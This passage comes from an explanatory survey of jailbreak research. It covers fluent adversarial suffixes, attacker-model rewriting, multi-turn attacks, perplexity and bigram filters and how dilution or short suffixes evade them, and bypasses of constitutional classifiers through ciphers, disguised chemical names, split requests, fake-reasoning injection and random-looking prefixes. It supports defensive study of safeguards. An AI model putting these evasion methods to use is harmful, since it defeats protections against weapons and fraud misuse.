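L(s) + λF(s),

where L is GCG's loss, F is the suffix's average negative log-probability per token under a language model (the logarithm of its perplexity), and λ sets how much fluency counts. With λ at zero, this is plain GCG.

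Suppose a gibberish suffix has an attack loss of 2.9 and a fluency loss of 9 (a perplexity of about 8,100), while a readable suffix has an attack loss of 3.4 and a fluency loss of 4 (a perplexity of about 55). The search minimizes the attack loss plus λ times the fluency loss. At λ = 0.05, the totals are 3.35 and 3.6, so the search selects the gibberish suffix. At λ = 0.2, they are 4.7 and 4.2, so it selects the readable suffix even though that is the weaker attack. The choice changes at λ = 0.1.

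COLD-Attack, a white-box method, adds a fluency term of this kind. BEAST builds the suffix one token at a time from a language model's likely continuations and keeps the candidates that help the attack most. Allowing less likely continuations gives the search more options but makes the text less readable. GASP and LIAR produce fluent text by having a language model write whole suffixes. The attacker then searches among the outputs, or samples many and keeps one that works.

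Shorter suffixes are easier to make fluent. Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack, a 2025 method, finds readable suffixes that average about three tokens. If fluent text offers roughly 14 choices per token, there are about 14³, or 2,700, fluent strings of that length, few enough to test one by one. About one in 12 billion three-token strings is fluent, compared with one in 10⁶⁷ for 20-token strings by the same rough count. An attacker who finds that three tokens are enough therefore loses little by using only readable suffixes.

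Several of these methods could produce a fairly natural or a fairly odd prompt for the same request, depending on the settings. A threat model that requires naturalness therefore needs a threshold, which will include some versions of a method and exclude others.

### When rewriting changes the request

An attacker model can get an answer by rewriting the request into something milder. If the original request was for working instructions and the rewritten one is for a general overview, the target may reply helpfully without giving the attacker what they wanted. GCG avoids this problem because it adds tokens to the request without changing its wording.

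TAP's off-topic check is a partial remedy. In Mehrotra and colleagues' example, the original request is for ways to cut down a stop sign. A prompt that asks how a criminal would do it passes the check, while a prompt about repairing a fallen sign fails. But a prompt can stay on topic and still ask for less than the original request. One of the PAPs that Zeng and colleagues print asks only for a high-level description of the chemistry of homemade explosives. Their judge compares the answer with the original request, which catches some of these cases, provided the judge has enough subject knowledge that it can detect missing or wrong details.

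Marking answers to harmful questions requires expertise that most judges lack. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, either through the system prompt or by fine-tuning, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

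tax = (accuracy before − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy before.

Refusals don't count towards the accuracy under the jailbreak, so the tax measures the quality of the answers that the attack obtains.

Llama 3.1 70B normally answers 93.9% of school mathematics problems correctly. PAIR reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR reduced accuracy by more than 80%, while TAP and an attack that translates the question into another language each reduced it by more than 40%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy only slightly but often failed to get an answer.

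An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of the quality of the answers it obtained. GCG and TAP succeeded about equally often on the school problems, but their taxes were very different, and TAP's was among the highest. Larger models did not reduce the tax, which was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as for the versions with 8 and 70 billion.

Drift in the question is one possible cause, but probably not the only one. Nikolić and colleagues told TAP's attacker model to leave the core of the question unchanged, and the jailbreak tax was still high. Either the attacker model changed the question anyway, or the story it built around the question distracted the target. A target can also reason badly when the attack leaves the question unchanged. In one example, a model solved a word problem about cargo but refused the same problem recast as drug trafficking. A many-shot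 attack got past the refusal without changing the recast problem, but the model answered 7 instead of 20 because it got an intermediate step wrong.

Math problems may exaggerate the damage, because changing one number ruins the answer, whereas a request for a phishing email can be paraphrased a good deal without losing its meaning. But the effect isn't limited to math. On multiple-choice biology questions, PAIR also reduced accuracy much more than fine-tuning did, although the two bypassed refusals about equally often.

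The loss of accuracy was smaller when Nikolić and colleagues relied on a commercial model's own safety training. They reworded school problems to be about crimes, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. PAIR and TAP then got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest drop in accuracy for any attack was 26%.

Some jailbreaks barely reduce a model's capabilities, so the loss known as the jailbreak tax does not come from bypassing safety training as such. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which relied mostly on experienced testers' jailbreaks, found that newer models stay capable when jailbroken. That fits the explanation that the loss comes mainly from clumsy automatic rewriting. The success rates of PAIR and TAP should therefore be discounted when the harm depends on getting details right.

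### Stronger attackers and longer conversations

PAIR's success rate depends on which model writes the attacks. Against Vicuna, it succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with the smaller Vicuna, and 69% with GPT-3.5, the largest of the three. Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training and difficulty producing the required format lowered GPT-3.5's success rate.

Targets have improved since then, and so have potential attackers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) models the success of PAIR, TAP and two similar attacks as a function of the gap between the attacker's and the target's benchmark scores, and examines at what gap human-like attacks would stop being feasible. On this view, a success rate depends on both models, so a target's resistance to Mixtral is little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker model from 2026.

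A reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, is an obvious choice of attacker, since PAIR already asks the attacking model for a written assessment before each revision. Attackers can also train a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a prompt succeeds. A model trained this way applies what it learned from earlier requests to new ones, whereas PAIR starts afresh with each request. *The Attacker Moves Second* used reinforcement learning, among other methods, to break 12 defences.

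Attackers can also spread an attack over several turns of a conversation. PAIR sends each attempt to the target in a new conversation, whereas in a multi-turn attack the target's earlier replies stay in context. The attacker can build on those replies by asking for a little more each time or reframing a refused question.

In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The models ran without the filters and system prompts that a finished product might add.

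| Model | Single-prompt success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The multi-turn rate was higher than the single-prompt rate for most models, but lower for all three Amazon models. Part of the difference may come from the test material, because the single prompts and the conversations were separate collections, both chosen partly for their difficulty. The requests included profanity and specialised advice as well as serious crimes, so the rates do not measure catastrophic harm specifically.

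The multi-turn rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attacks, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each. The share of conversations with at least one success could therefore be higher than the rate in the table.

The choice of model mattered more than the conversational strategy. Of the five strategies, role-play had the highest average success rate, at 30%, and Crescendo, which escalates gradually, had the lowest, at 20%. Within each strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, so a setting that the end user may never see can matter more than the attacker's approach.

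Cisco's tests reached the general press in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, cites a Wall Street Journal account of researchers who steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini towards information about biological weapons within five turns. The headline also gives success rates of up to 88%. The highest multi-turn rate in Conley and Chang's May report is also 88%, but that is the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast across every kind of request. If the headline figure comes from that report, it is not a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

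## Filtering prompts by how unlikely their wording is

A developer can use a small program to score each prompt by how unlikely its wording is and reject the highest-scoring ones before they reach the chat model. The program doesn't need information about which subjects are harmful. Researchers proposed such filters within months of GCG's publication, and their first results looked very good.

### Calculating perplexity

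A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)).

Equivalently, perplexity is the T-th root of the product of the inverse probabilities. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/400, the inverses multiply to 8,000, and the perplexity is the cube root, 20. One surprising token raises the score only modestly when the other tokens are easy to predict.

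The score depends on which model calculates it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that attack papers typically use the target model, whereas defenders more often score every prompt with one separate, capable model. A prompt with a low score in an attack paper may therefore get a high score from a defender's filter. Thresholds don't carry over between models, so a limit of 1,000 under GPT-2 is a different standard from the same limit under a newer model.

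### The first filters

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts that GCG had produced against Vicuna 7B. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The only prompts below 200 still ended in the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts from. Their perplexity was under 18 because a repeated symbol is easy to predict, and they did not work as attacks.

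They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Proper English mostly scored low, but some innocent prompts had a perplexity ten times as high as the attacks'. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or words from other languages. A few one-word messages, such as "Continue" and "thanks", had no score because there was no earlier text to predict them from.

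Length helped separate the two groups, because a GCG prompt contains a whole request plus a 20-token suffix, while the strangest innocent prompts were very short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length, and it caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set. It caught none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks, whose wording is as ordinary as a normal prompt's.

An attacker who knows about the filter can try to optimise against it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) were the first to test this for GCG in detail, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a standard set of plain harmful requests, so that only text added by an attack would trigger the filter. The filter stopped practically all GCG prompts that had not been optimised against it, on five models of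 about seven billion parameters.

Jain and colleagues then added a fluency term to GCG's loss, giving it a share α of the total weight. At α = 0.1, the prompts almost always passed the filter, but they succeeded only about as often as the harmful request with no suffix. They also tried a windowed filter, which cuts the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and rejects the whole prompt if any chunk's wording is too unlikely. Only about 20% of the adapted prompts passed this filter.

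This made the filter seem sufficient, since GCG could not satisfy both goals at once. Jain and colleagues claimed only that the defence held against "currently available optimizers", and one of their own results already pointed to a weakness against short suffixes. With α still at 0.1, a 10-token suffix succeeded on 52% of requests and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% for a 20-token suffix.

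Newer work confirms that perplexity separates unadapted GCG strings from real messages. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) studies secret queries that a developer can use to recognise a stolen copy of a model. The paper compared 128 of these queries, produced by a method based on GCG, with real users' messages to chatbots. Perplexity measured with a model of only one billion parameters separated the two groups almost perfectly.

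### Diluting the score

A filter that scores the whole prompt can miss an unlikely passage, because perplexity is an average and ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt lowers it. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, exploited this weakness in a test where an attack succeeded if the model wrote the word "purple", so success could be judged without error. They fine-tuned three small models never to write the word, then used GCG to find suffixes that made the models write it. A perplexity filter stopped all of these prompts.

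The team then put a passage of plain, predictable prose in front of each prompt. The filtered Vicuna model now avoided the word on only 7% of prompts and the filtered Llama 2 model on 24%. The third model, a version of the original Llama, never avoided it.

Suppose a request has 20 tokens with an average loss (negative log-probability) of 4, and the suffix has 20 tokens with an average loss of 9. The attacker then adds 400 tokens of predictable prose with an average loss of 1.6.

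| Text | Tokens | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 20 | 4.0 | 55 |
| Request and suffix | 40 | 6.5 | 665 |
| Prose, request and suffix | 440 | 2.05 | 8 |

The complete attack now looks more natural than the request on its own. Kim and colleagues also found that almost all of their adapted prompts scored below every prompt without a suffix. They concluded that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped the attack. That goes a little too far, because if the attacks score lower than any natural prompt, a filter could reject unusually low scores as well as high ones. The attacker could then add less prose, so that the score stays in the normal range, and a filter that scores the whole prompt could not detect the attack.

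*Someone Hid It* (2026) reports a similar result for documents. Its attack alters a single document to manipulate a search system built on a language model. The change raised the perplexity of every altered document, but never above the highest perplexity in a collection of around 50,000 innocent documents. A filter strict enough to remove the 100 innocent documents with the highest perplexity would still have missed most of the altered ones.

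A windowed filter largely solves the dilution problem, because prose elsewhere in the prompt hardly affects the score of a window that contains only gibberish. But the windows should overlap. In the example above, a burst of ten suffix tokens has a perplexity of about 8,100 on its own. If the burst is split evenly between two fixed ten-token chunks, each chunk contains five strange tokens and five ordinary ones and scores only 665. A window that moves one token at a time will eventually contain the whole burst.

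### A filter that counts pairs

The filter that Boreiko and colleagues designed uses overlapping windows and doesn't need a neural network. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (a bigram) occurs in about a trillion tokens of text. The probability of a token is then the share of occasions on which it follows the token before it:

p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁) = count(xᵢ₋₁ xᵢ) / count(xᵢ₋₁).

A pair that never occurs in the collection has to get a small artificial probability, since a zero would make the perplexity infinite.

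The filter looks at eight tokens at a time. Eight tokens make seven pairs, so the perplexity of a window is

PPL₂ = (Π 1/p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁))^(1/7), with i running from 2 to 8.

A prompt passes if none of its windows exceeds 38,276, a threshold chosen to let 99.9% of natural text through.

Suppose five of the seven pairs each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other two each have a probability of 1 in 100 million. The perplexity is (1,000⁵ × 100,000,000²)^(1/7), or about 27,000, and the window passes. If three pairs are that rare, the perplexity is about 139,000 and the window fails.

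The threshold is lenient because a window fails only if the pair counts predict it worse than a blind guess among the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, which has a perplexity of 32,000. A model of pairs also predicts each token from only the previous one, so text can pass this filter without being readable. For example, "at the end of the first time I was in the same" consists entirely of common pairs but doesn't mean anything.

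In return, the score is the same whichever model the filter protects, and anyone can look up which pair caused a rejection. Boreiko and colleagues object to perplexity scores from language models because such scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared between models. But they got the same result when they repeated their test with filters that use those scores.

### Attacks on the pair filter

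Boreiko and colleagues tested GCG, PRS, PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST on ten open models, all now old, using 300 harmful requests. They first ran the attacks as published. The filter cut the success rates of GCG and PRS to about zero but barely lowered the success rate of PAIR, whose attacker model writes ordinary prose.

They then adapted the attacks so that each search kept only text that passed the filter. PRS succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without the filter. GCG succeeded on 24% and PAIR on 13%.

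Jain and colleagues got very different results a year earlier, probably in part because their attacker accounted for the filter differently. They added perplexity to the loss, so the search kept giving up attack strength for fluency even after the text was fluent enough to pass. A search with a fixed limit can ignore fluency until it reaches the limit, and then use any strange pairs the limit allows. The successful attacks did rely on pairs that are rare or missing in ordinary text, including some typical of Reddit posts or code.

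PRS's 82% can't be attributed entirely to gibberish, because the method's handwritten template passes the filter unchanged. GCG has no template, so its results show more clearly how well an optimised suffix works alone against the filter.

An attacker facing this filter would still have done 69 percentage points better with an adapted PRS than with PAIR. The filter doesn't make attackers switch to fluent prose, at least when they can see the target's output probabilities and make thousands of queries. It does stop attackers who copy a published suffix unchanged.

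A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also rejects more natural text. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the filter would reject 5% of natural text instead of 0.1%, the success rate of PRS stayed below about 25% on Llama 2 7B.

### The cost to innocent users

Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million prompts and one in 10,000 is a gibberish attack. A filter that catches every attack and wrongly rejects 0.1% of normal prompts raises about 1,100 alarms, of which 100 are real. If it wrongly rejects 5% of normal prompts, it raises about 50,100 alarms for the same 100 attacks. Jain and colleagues found that their windowed filter rejected an average of 9% of harmless instructions, ranging from 2% to 16% depending on which model did the scoring. They called losing one user query in ten "untenable".

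The error rate also varies by language. At the standard threshold, Boreiko and colleagues' filter rejected 0.3% of requests in English and 68.7% in Finnish, probably because the collection used to count pairs contains little Finnish, so common Finnish pairs look rare. A company could fix this for Finnish speakers by collecting counts for each language it supports, but that would give attackers a new set of permitted pairs to choose from, and people often mix languages within a message.

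Ordinary mistakes can raise perplexity as much as a foreign language can. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that, under GPT-2, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and the misspelled "This film is goodd" 1,045. Alon and Kamfonas, who also used GPT-2, found that the best single threshold for their data was 997, so a perplexity-only filter set there would have blocked the misspelled sentence. Such false positives are one reason they added length to their classifier.

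Code is harder to accommodate. Programmers may paste in error logs or compressed file names, which can contain long runs of improbable tokens. Alon and Kamfonas suggest that a perplexity filter might also catch jailbreaks written in cipher or in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. But developers also send Base64 to chatbots for good reasons, and a score based on wording doesn't distinguish an encoded image from an encoded request for a weapon, so someone would have to decode the text.

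A windowed filter rejects a whole prompt if a single window exceeds the threshold, so it wrongly rejects long prompts more often than short ones, a problem that tests on short instructions don't reveal. Suppose that one in 100,000 windows of harmless text exceeds the threshold and that the windows are independent. A 50-token question has 43 windows of eight tokens and about a 0.04% chance of rejection. A 20,000-token report has 19,993 windows and about an 18% chance. Real windows overlap, so failures cluster and the report's true chance would be lower, but still much higher than the question's. A threshold set on one-paragraph prompts will therefore reject too many of the long documents that people now give to AI systems.

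Jain and colleagues proposed a milder use for such filters. Instead of rejecting a high-scoring prompt, the developer could send it to a slower check, or review accounts that repeatedly send such prompts. A harmless prompt flagged by mistake would then use some extra computing time instead of being refused. The filter would still miss any attack that scores below the threshold.

### Fluent attacks under a stricter filter

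Boreiko and colleagues found that their filter barely affected PAIR. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a filter that uses a version of Llama 3 8B to score every run of ten tokens. They set the threshold so that the filter would reject 0.5% of harmless prompts, and tested 159 harmful requests. The figures below are attack success rates without and with the filter.

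| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Request with no attack | 34% → 34% | 43% → 43% |
| GCG | 90% → 0% | 79% → 0% |
| PRS | 85% → 3% | 82% → 3% |
| AutoDAN | 89% → 0% | 62% → 0% |
| PAIR | 66% → 19% | 57% → 19% |
| TAP | 70% → 15% | 70% → 20% |
| LatentBreak | 75% → 67% | 87% → 84% |

The filter stopped at least two thirds of the successful PAIR and TAP prompts on these models. It also stopped AutoDAN completely, even though AutoDAN's prompts have low perplexity on average. Mura and colleagues explain that a long, fluent template hides local spikes in perplexity when the whole prompt gets one score, but scoring the prompt in windows reveals them. PAIR and TAP prompts are several times as long as the original request and also tend to contain a few stretches of unlikely wording.

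Several differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results on PAIR. A neural model predicts each token from everything before it, so it can give a low probability to a phrase even if each pair of tokens in it is common. The threshold was also stricter, allowing 0.5% false alarms instead of 0.1%. Mura and colleagues set it using only 600 harmless prompts, so just three were above it. Those prompts came from instruction collections in which language models wrote much of the text, and they probably contain fewer typos, logs and fragments than real traffic. On messier prompts, the same false-alarm rate would require a higher threshold, and more PAIR prompts would pass.

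None of the older attacks in the table took the filter into account. PAIR could do so with little redesign, because it already tries a different prompt after a refusal and could treat a blocked prompt as another refusal. The 19% is therefore a poor guide to what PAIR could achieve if it were adapted to the filter.

The filter only slightly reduces the success rate of LatentBreak, the attack that Mura and colleagues introduce. LatentBreak replaces individual words in the harmful request with near-synonyms and keeps a replacement if it moves the target's internal state closer to the state that harmless prompts produce. This requires access to the target's internals. A second model checks that the request still means the same thing. The result is usually only 6–33% longer than the original request and contains no template or suffix, so a wording filter has little to detect, even though the attack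 doesn't minimise perplexity. On Llama 3 8B, which refused all the plain requests, LatentBreak succeeded on 28% without the filter and 24% with it.

The first row of the table shows that Vicuna answered a third of the harmful requests when asked directly. The perplexity filter let those requests through because they are ordinary English.

### Short suffixes

A short suffix is easier to make fluent, and a windowed filter also allows it to contain less likely token pairs. Under Boreiko and colleagues' threshold, the inverse probabilities of the seven pairs in a window can multiply to at most 38,276⁷, or about 10³². In a window full of gibberish, each pair can have a probability of about 1 in 38,000 on average. If the attacker adds only three tokens at the end of a prompt, the final window contains four ordinary pairs. If each of these has a probability of 1 in 1,000, their inverse probabilities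 multiply to 10¹². That leaves 10²⁰ for the other three pairs, so each of those can be as rare as 1 in 5 million.

A defender can remove this advantage by shortening the window. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their short suffixes on Llama 3 8B behind a filter that scores three tokens at a time, about the length of the average suffix. The filter rejects anything above the 99th percentile of clean text, a stricter threshold than Boreiko and colleagues' 99.9%.

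| Attack | Suffix length | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 tokens | 42% | 0% |
| COLD-Attack | 20 tokens | 35% | 26% |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack | about 3 tokens | 100% | 87% |

COLD-Attack, which includes fluency in its loss, kept about three quarters of its successes, while GCG and two other gibberish attacks kept none. Xiu and colleagues attribute their own result to suffixes that read as ordinary phrases. No part of an ordinary phrase is unlikely enough to stand out, so a shorter window doesn't help the filter catch it.

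The 87% probably overstates how effective three fluent words are. Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack ran with the filter in place and could adapt to it, while the other attacks were not redesigned for it. It also counts as succeeding on a request if any reply in up to 30 rounds scores high enough, so some of its successes may come from repeated tries alone. Even so, the filter itself lowered the attack's success rate by only 13 percentage points. A threshold low enough to block these suffixes would also block the same everyday phrases in harmless prompts.

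## Classifiers that judge meaning, and what gets past them

Perplexity filters miss jailbreaks written in ordinary English. Pratap and colleagues tested one 3,000 times on fluent prompts, and it flagged none. A safeguard classifier is instead trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. It should classify a question about nerve gas the same way whether it is written in plain English, in French or as dialogue in a play.

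### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the classifiers that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The researchers start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every entry. The researchers translate and paraphrase these, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. Because the same forbidden question appears in many styles under the same label, the classifier has to learn the subject rather than the style. Examples of permitted content keep it from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

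The first version used two classifiers. One read the prompt, and its training also taught it to block attempts to agree on a code for the answer. The other scored the answer while the main model was still writing it. After each token t, it estimated the probability pₜ that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off as soon as

max(p₁, …, pₜ) > threshold.

Suppose the threshold for stopping an answer is 0.8. The answer might score 0.05 during its polite opening, 0.30 when it lists equipment and 0.85 when it names the first restricted chemical, at which point it stops. Users can start reading immediately, but they keep any text that appeared before the answer stopped. A software fault in one test let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after an answer should have stopped, and for a while this looked like a successful attack on the classifiers.

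An ordinary GCG suffix does little against this system. It may get the main model to comply, but the output classifier scores only the answer, which still describes the weapon in plain words.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, because making a weapon involves many steps and an amateur would need help with most of them. In a simplified model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, if the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because once it works at one step, it works at the others too.

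In the first large test, 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for prizes of up to $15,000. Anthropic usually says they spent more than 3,000 hours, the low end of an estimate centred on 4,720. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model provides. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to deploy.

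In the best attacks in that test, participants either reworded the question until it seemed innocent, for example by asking about proteins in general instead of a named toxin, or asked for very long answers, which gained points from the automatic grader because of their length. These attacks didn't use famous jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues later gave a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safety training, and only 16% produced an answer that the grader counted as harmful. They suspect that the participants had changed the questions too much. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

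The team then built a version focused on chemical weapons that needed less computation. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The rise in refusals is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The often-quoted figure of 3,700 hours comes from a separate public challenge in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names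 of chemicals with harmless words. The conditions helped the attackers, because a grader told them which answers were detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

### The 2026 successor

Classifiers that checked the prompt and the answer separately missed some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered pieces of a harmful request through innocent material and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer seemed harmless to a classifier that couldn't check it against the prompt. Such tricks can leave the attacker with worse answers. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Encoding can also hide a request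 from a safeguard until something decodes it. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reports one such technique.

Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, so the team added a classifier that needs less compute to screen all traffic first. The exchange classifier then had to check only about 10% of exchanges.

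In the final system, a linear probe screens traffic by applying a simple formula to numbers that the main model already computes while it writes. If h is the list of those numbers at a given token, the probe's score is w · h + b, where training sets the weights w and the constant b. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

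In the table, a vulnerability counts as serious if one attack got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the old design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
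| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's clearest improvement is its lower cost, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of the cost of running the main model. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the retrained version of the old design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

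The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the intermediate ones is weak. If testers found serious vulnerabilities at the same rate as they did in the exchange classifier, they would expect to find 1.75 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none almost half the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and prizes between some of the tests. Testers found no universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours. They also found none during the prize programme for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

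### Why a persuasive prompt may fail

PAP, which rewrites a request using a persuasion technique, worked well against chat models because its prompts included a reason to answer. A classifier only has to detect forbidden content, not judge whether the user's reason is good enough. The rewritten prompt must therefore hide its subject from the input classifier while leaving it clear enough for the main model to answer. If it succeeds, the output classifier still checks the answer.

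*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) tested this with an open copy of such a pipeline. The main model was Qwen3 14B, and Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, classified its inputs and outputs. The team gave Gemma instructions and a few examples but no extra training. They allowed PAP up to 40 rewrites of each request and counted one fully harmful answer as a success.

PAP had a 0% success rate on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible innocent use. It did better on a broader set in which many requests had both harmful and harmless uses. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a persuasive rewrite can make such a request seem benign and get an answer that looks responsible but still contains the harmful information. This is harder to do with a request that has only harmful uses.

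The team then designed STACK, an attack on the whole pipeline that kept PAP for the main model and added optimised strings aimed at each classifier. The best of four versions succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests. When the team removed the classifiers, STACK did worse than plain PAP because the extra strings interfered with the answer. An evaluation without the classifiers would therefore rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

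The 71% result is impressive in one respect, because the team set the classifiers to reject 15% of harmless queries, far more than a commercial service could tolerate. But these classifiers had no specialised training and scored an answer only once it was complete. The attacker could also tell which part of the pipeline had blocked a prompt, which let the team attack the parts one at a time. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look the same and take the same time.

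A second version of STACK, developed on a different pipeline, succeeded on 33% of requests. The team chose its strings partly by testing them on the target's individual components, so an attacker without that access would probably do worse. This version would also fail against classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it, because it relies on a string that comes after the harmful text.

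### When style matters more than meaning

The main model can be much more sensitive to style than a classifier should be. Chat software labels each piece of text by its source, such as the user, a web page or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes an attack in which the user's message includes a passage that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that the model should comply.

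This attack succeeded on about 60% of 313 harmful requests, averaged over six OpenAI models. The rate was above 80% for three of them and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 family. Without the attack, the models answered at most 4% of the requests. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%).

Ye and colleagues then had another model rephrase the fake reasoning so that it kept its argument but lost its characteristic style. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Because rephrasing can accidentally change more than style, they also trained a probe on the internals of open models to estimate whether a model was treating text as its own reasoning. The fake reasoning averaged 79% on this measure, the model's real reasoning 68%, and the rephrased versions 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from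 9% in the group with the lowest probe scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

Ye and colleagues use the term role confusion to mean that the model infers who is speaking from how the text sounds and largely ignores the label. Both versions of the passage are readable prose, so requiring attacks to look natural would not distinguish them, despite the sixfold difference in success. A classifier that judged meaning should block both, because the harmful request appears unchanged in the prompt. However, weapons classifiers probably wouldn't cover most of the 313 requests, since the set also includes subjects such as fraud, hate speech and disinformation.

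### Random-looking prefixes that worked in 2026

Gibberish can still get past classifiers, even if they stop GCG suffixes and recognise forbidden subjects in any style. The main example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. In February 2026, it reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) that random-looking prefixes got harmful questions past the biological-weapons classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The automated search that found these prefixes had no access to weights, gradients or scores. Its only feedback was whether the system had blocked each query.

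Each score below is the share of expected technical details that the answers contained, on questions not used in the search. These are not attack success rates. Without the attack, every score was 0%. The averages exclude empty replies.

| Model guarded | Search | Average score | Best of 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 660,000 queries, $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with follow-up prompting | Same | 68% | 80.4% |
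| GPT-5 | 800,000 queries, $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

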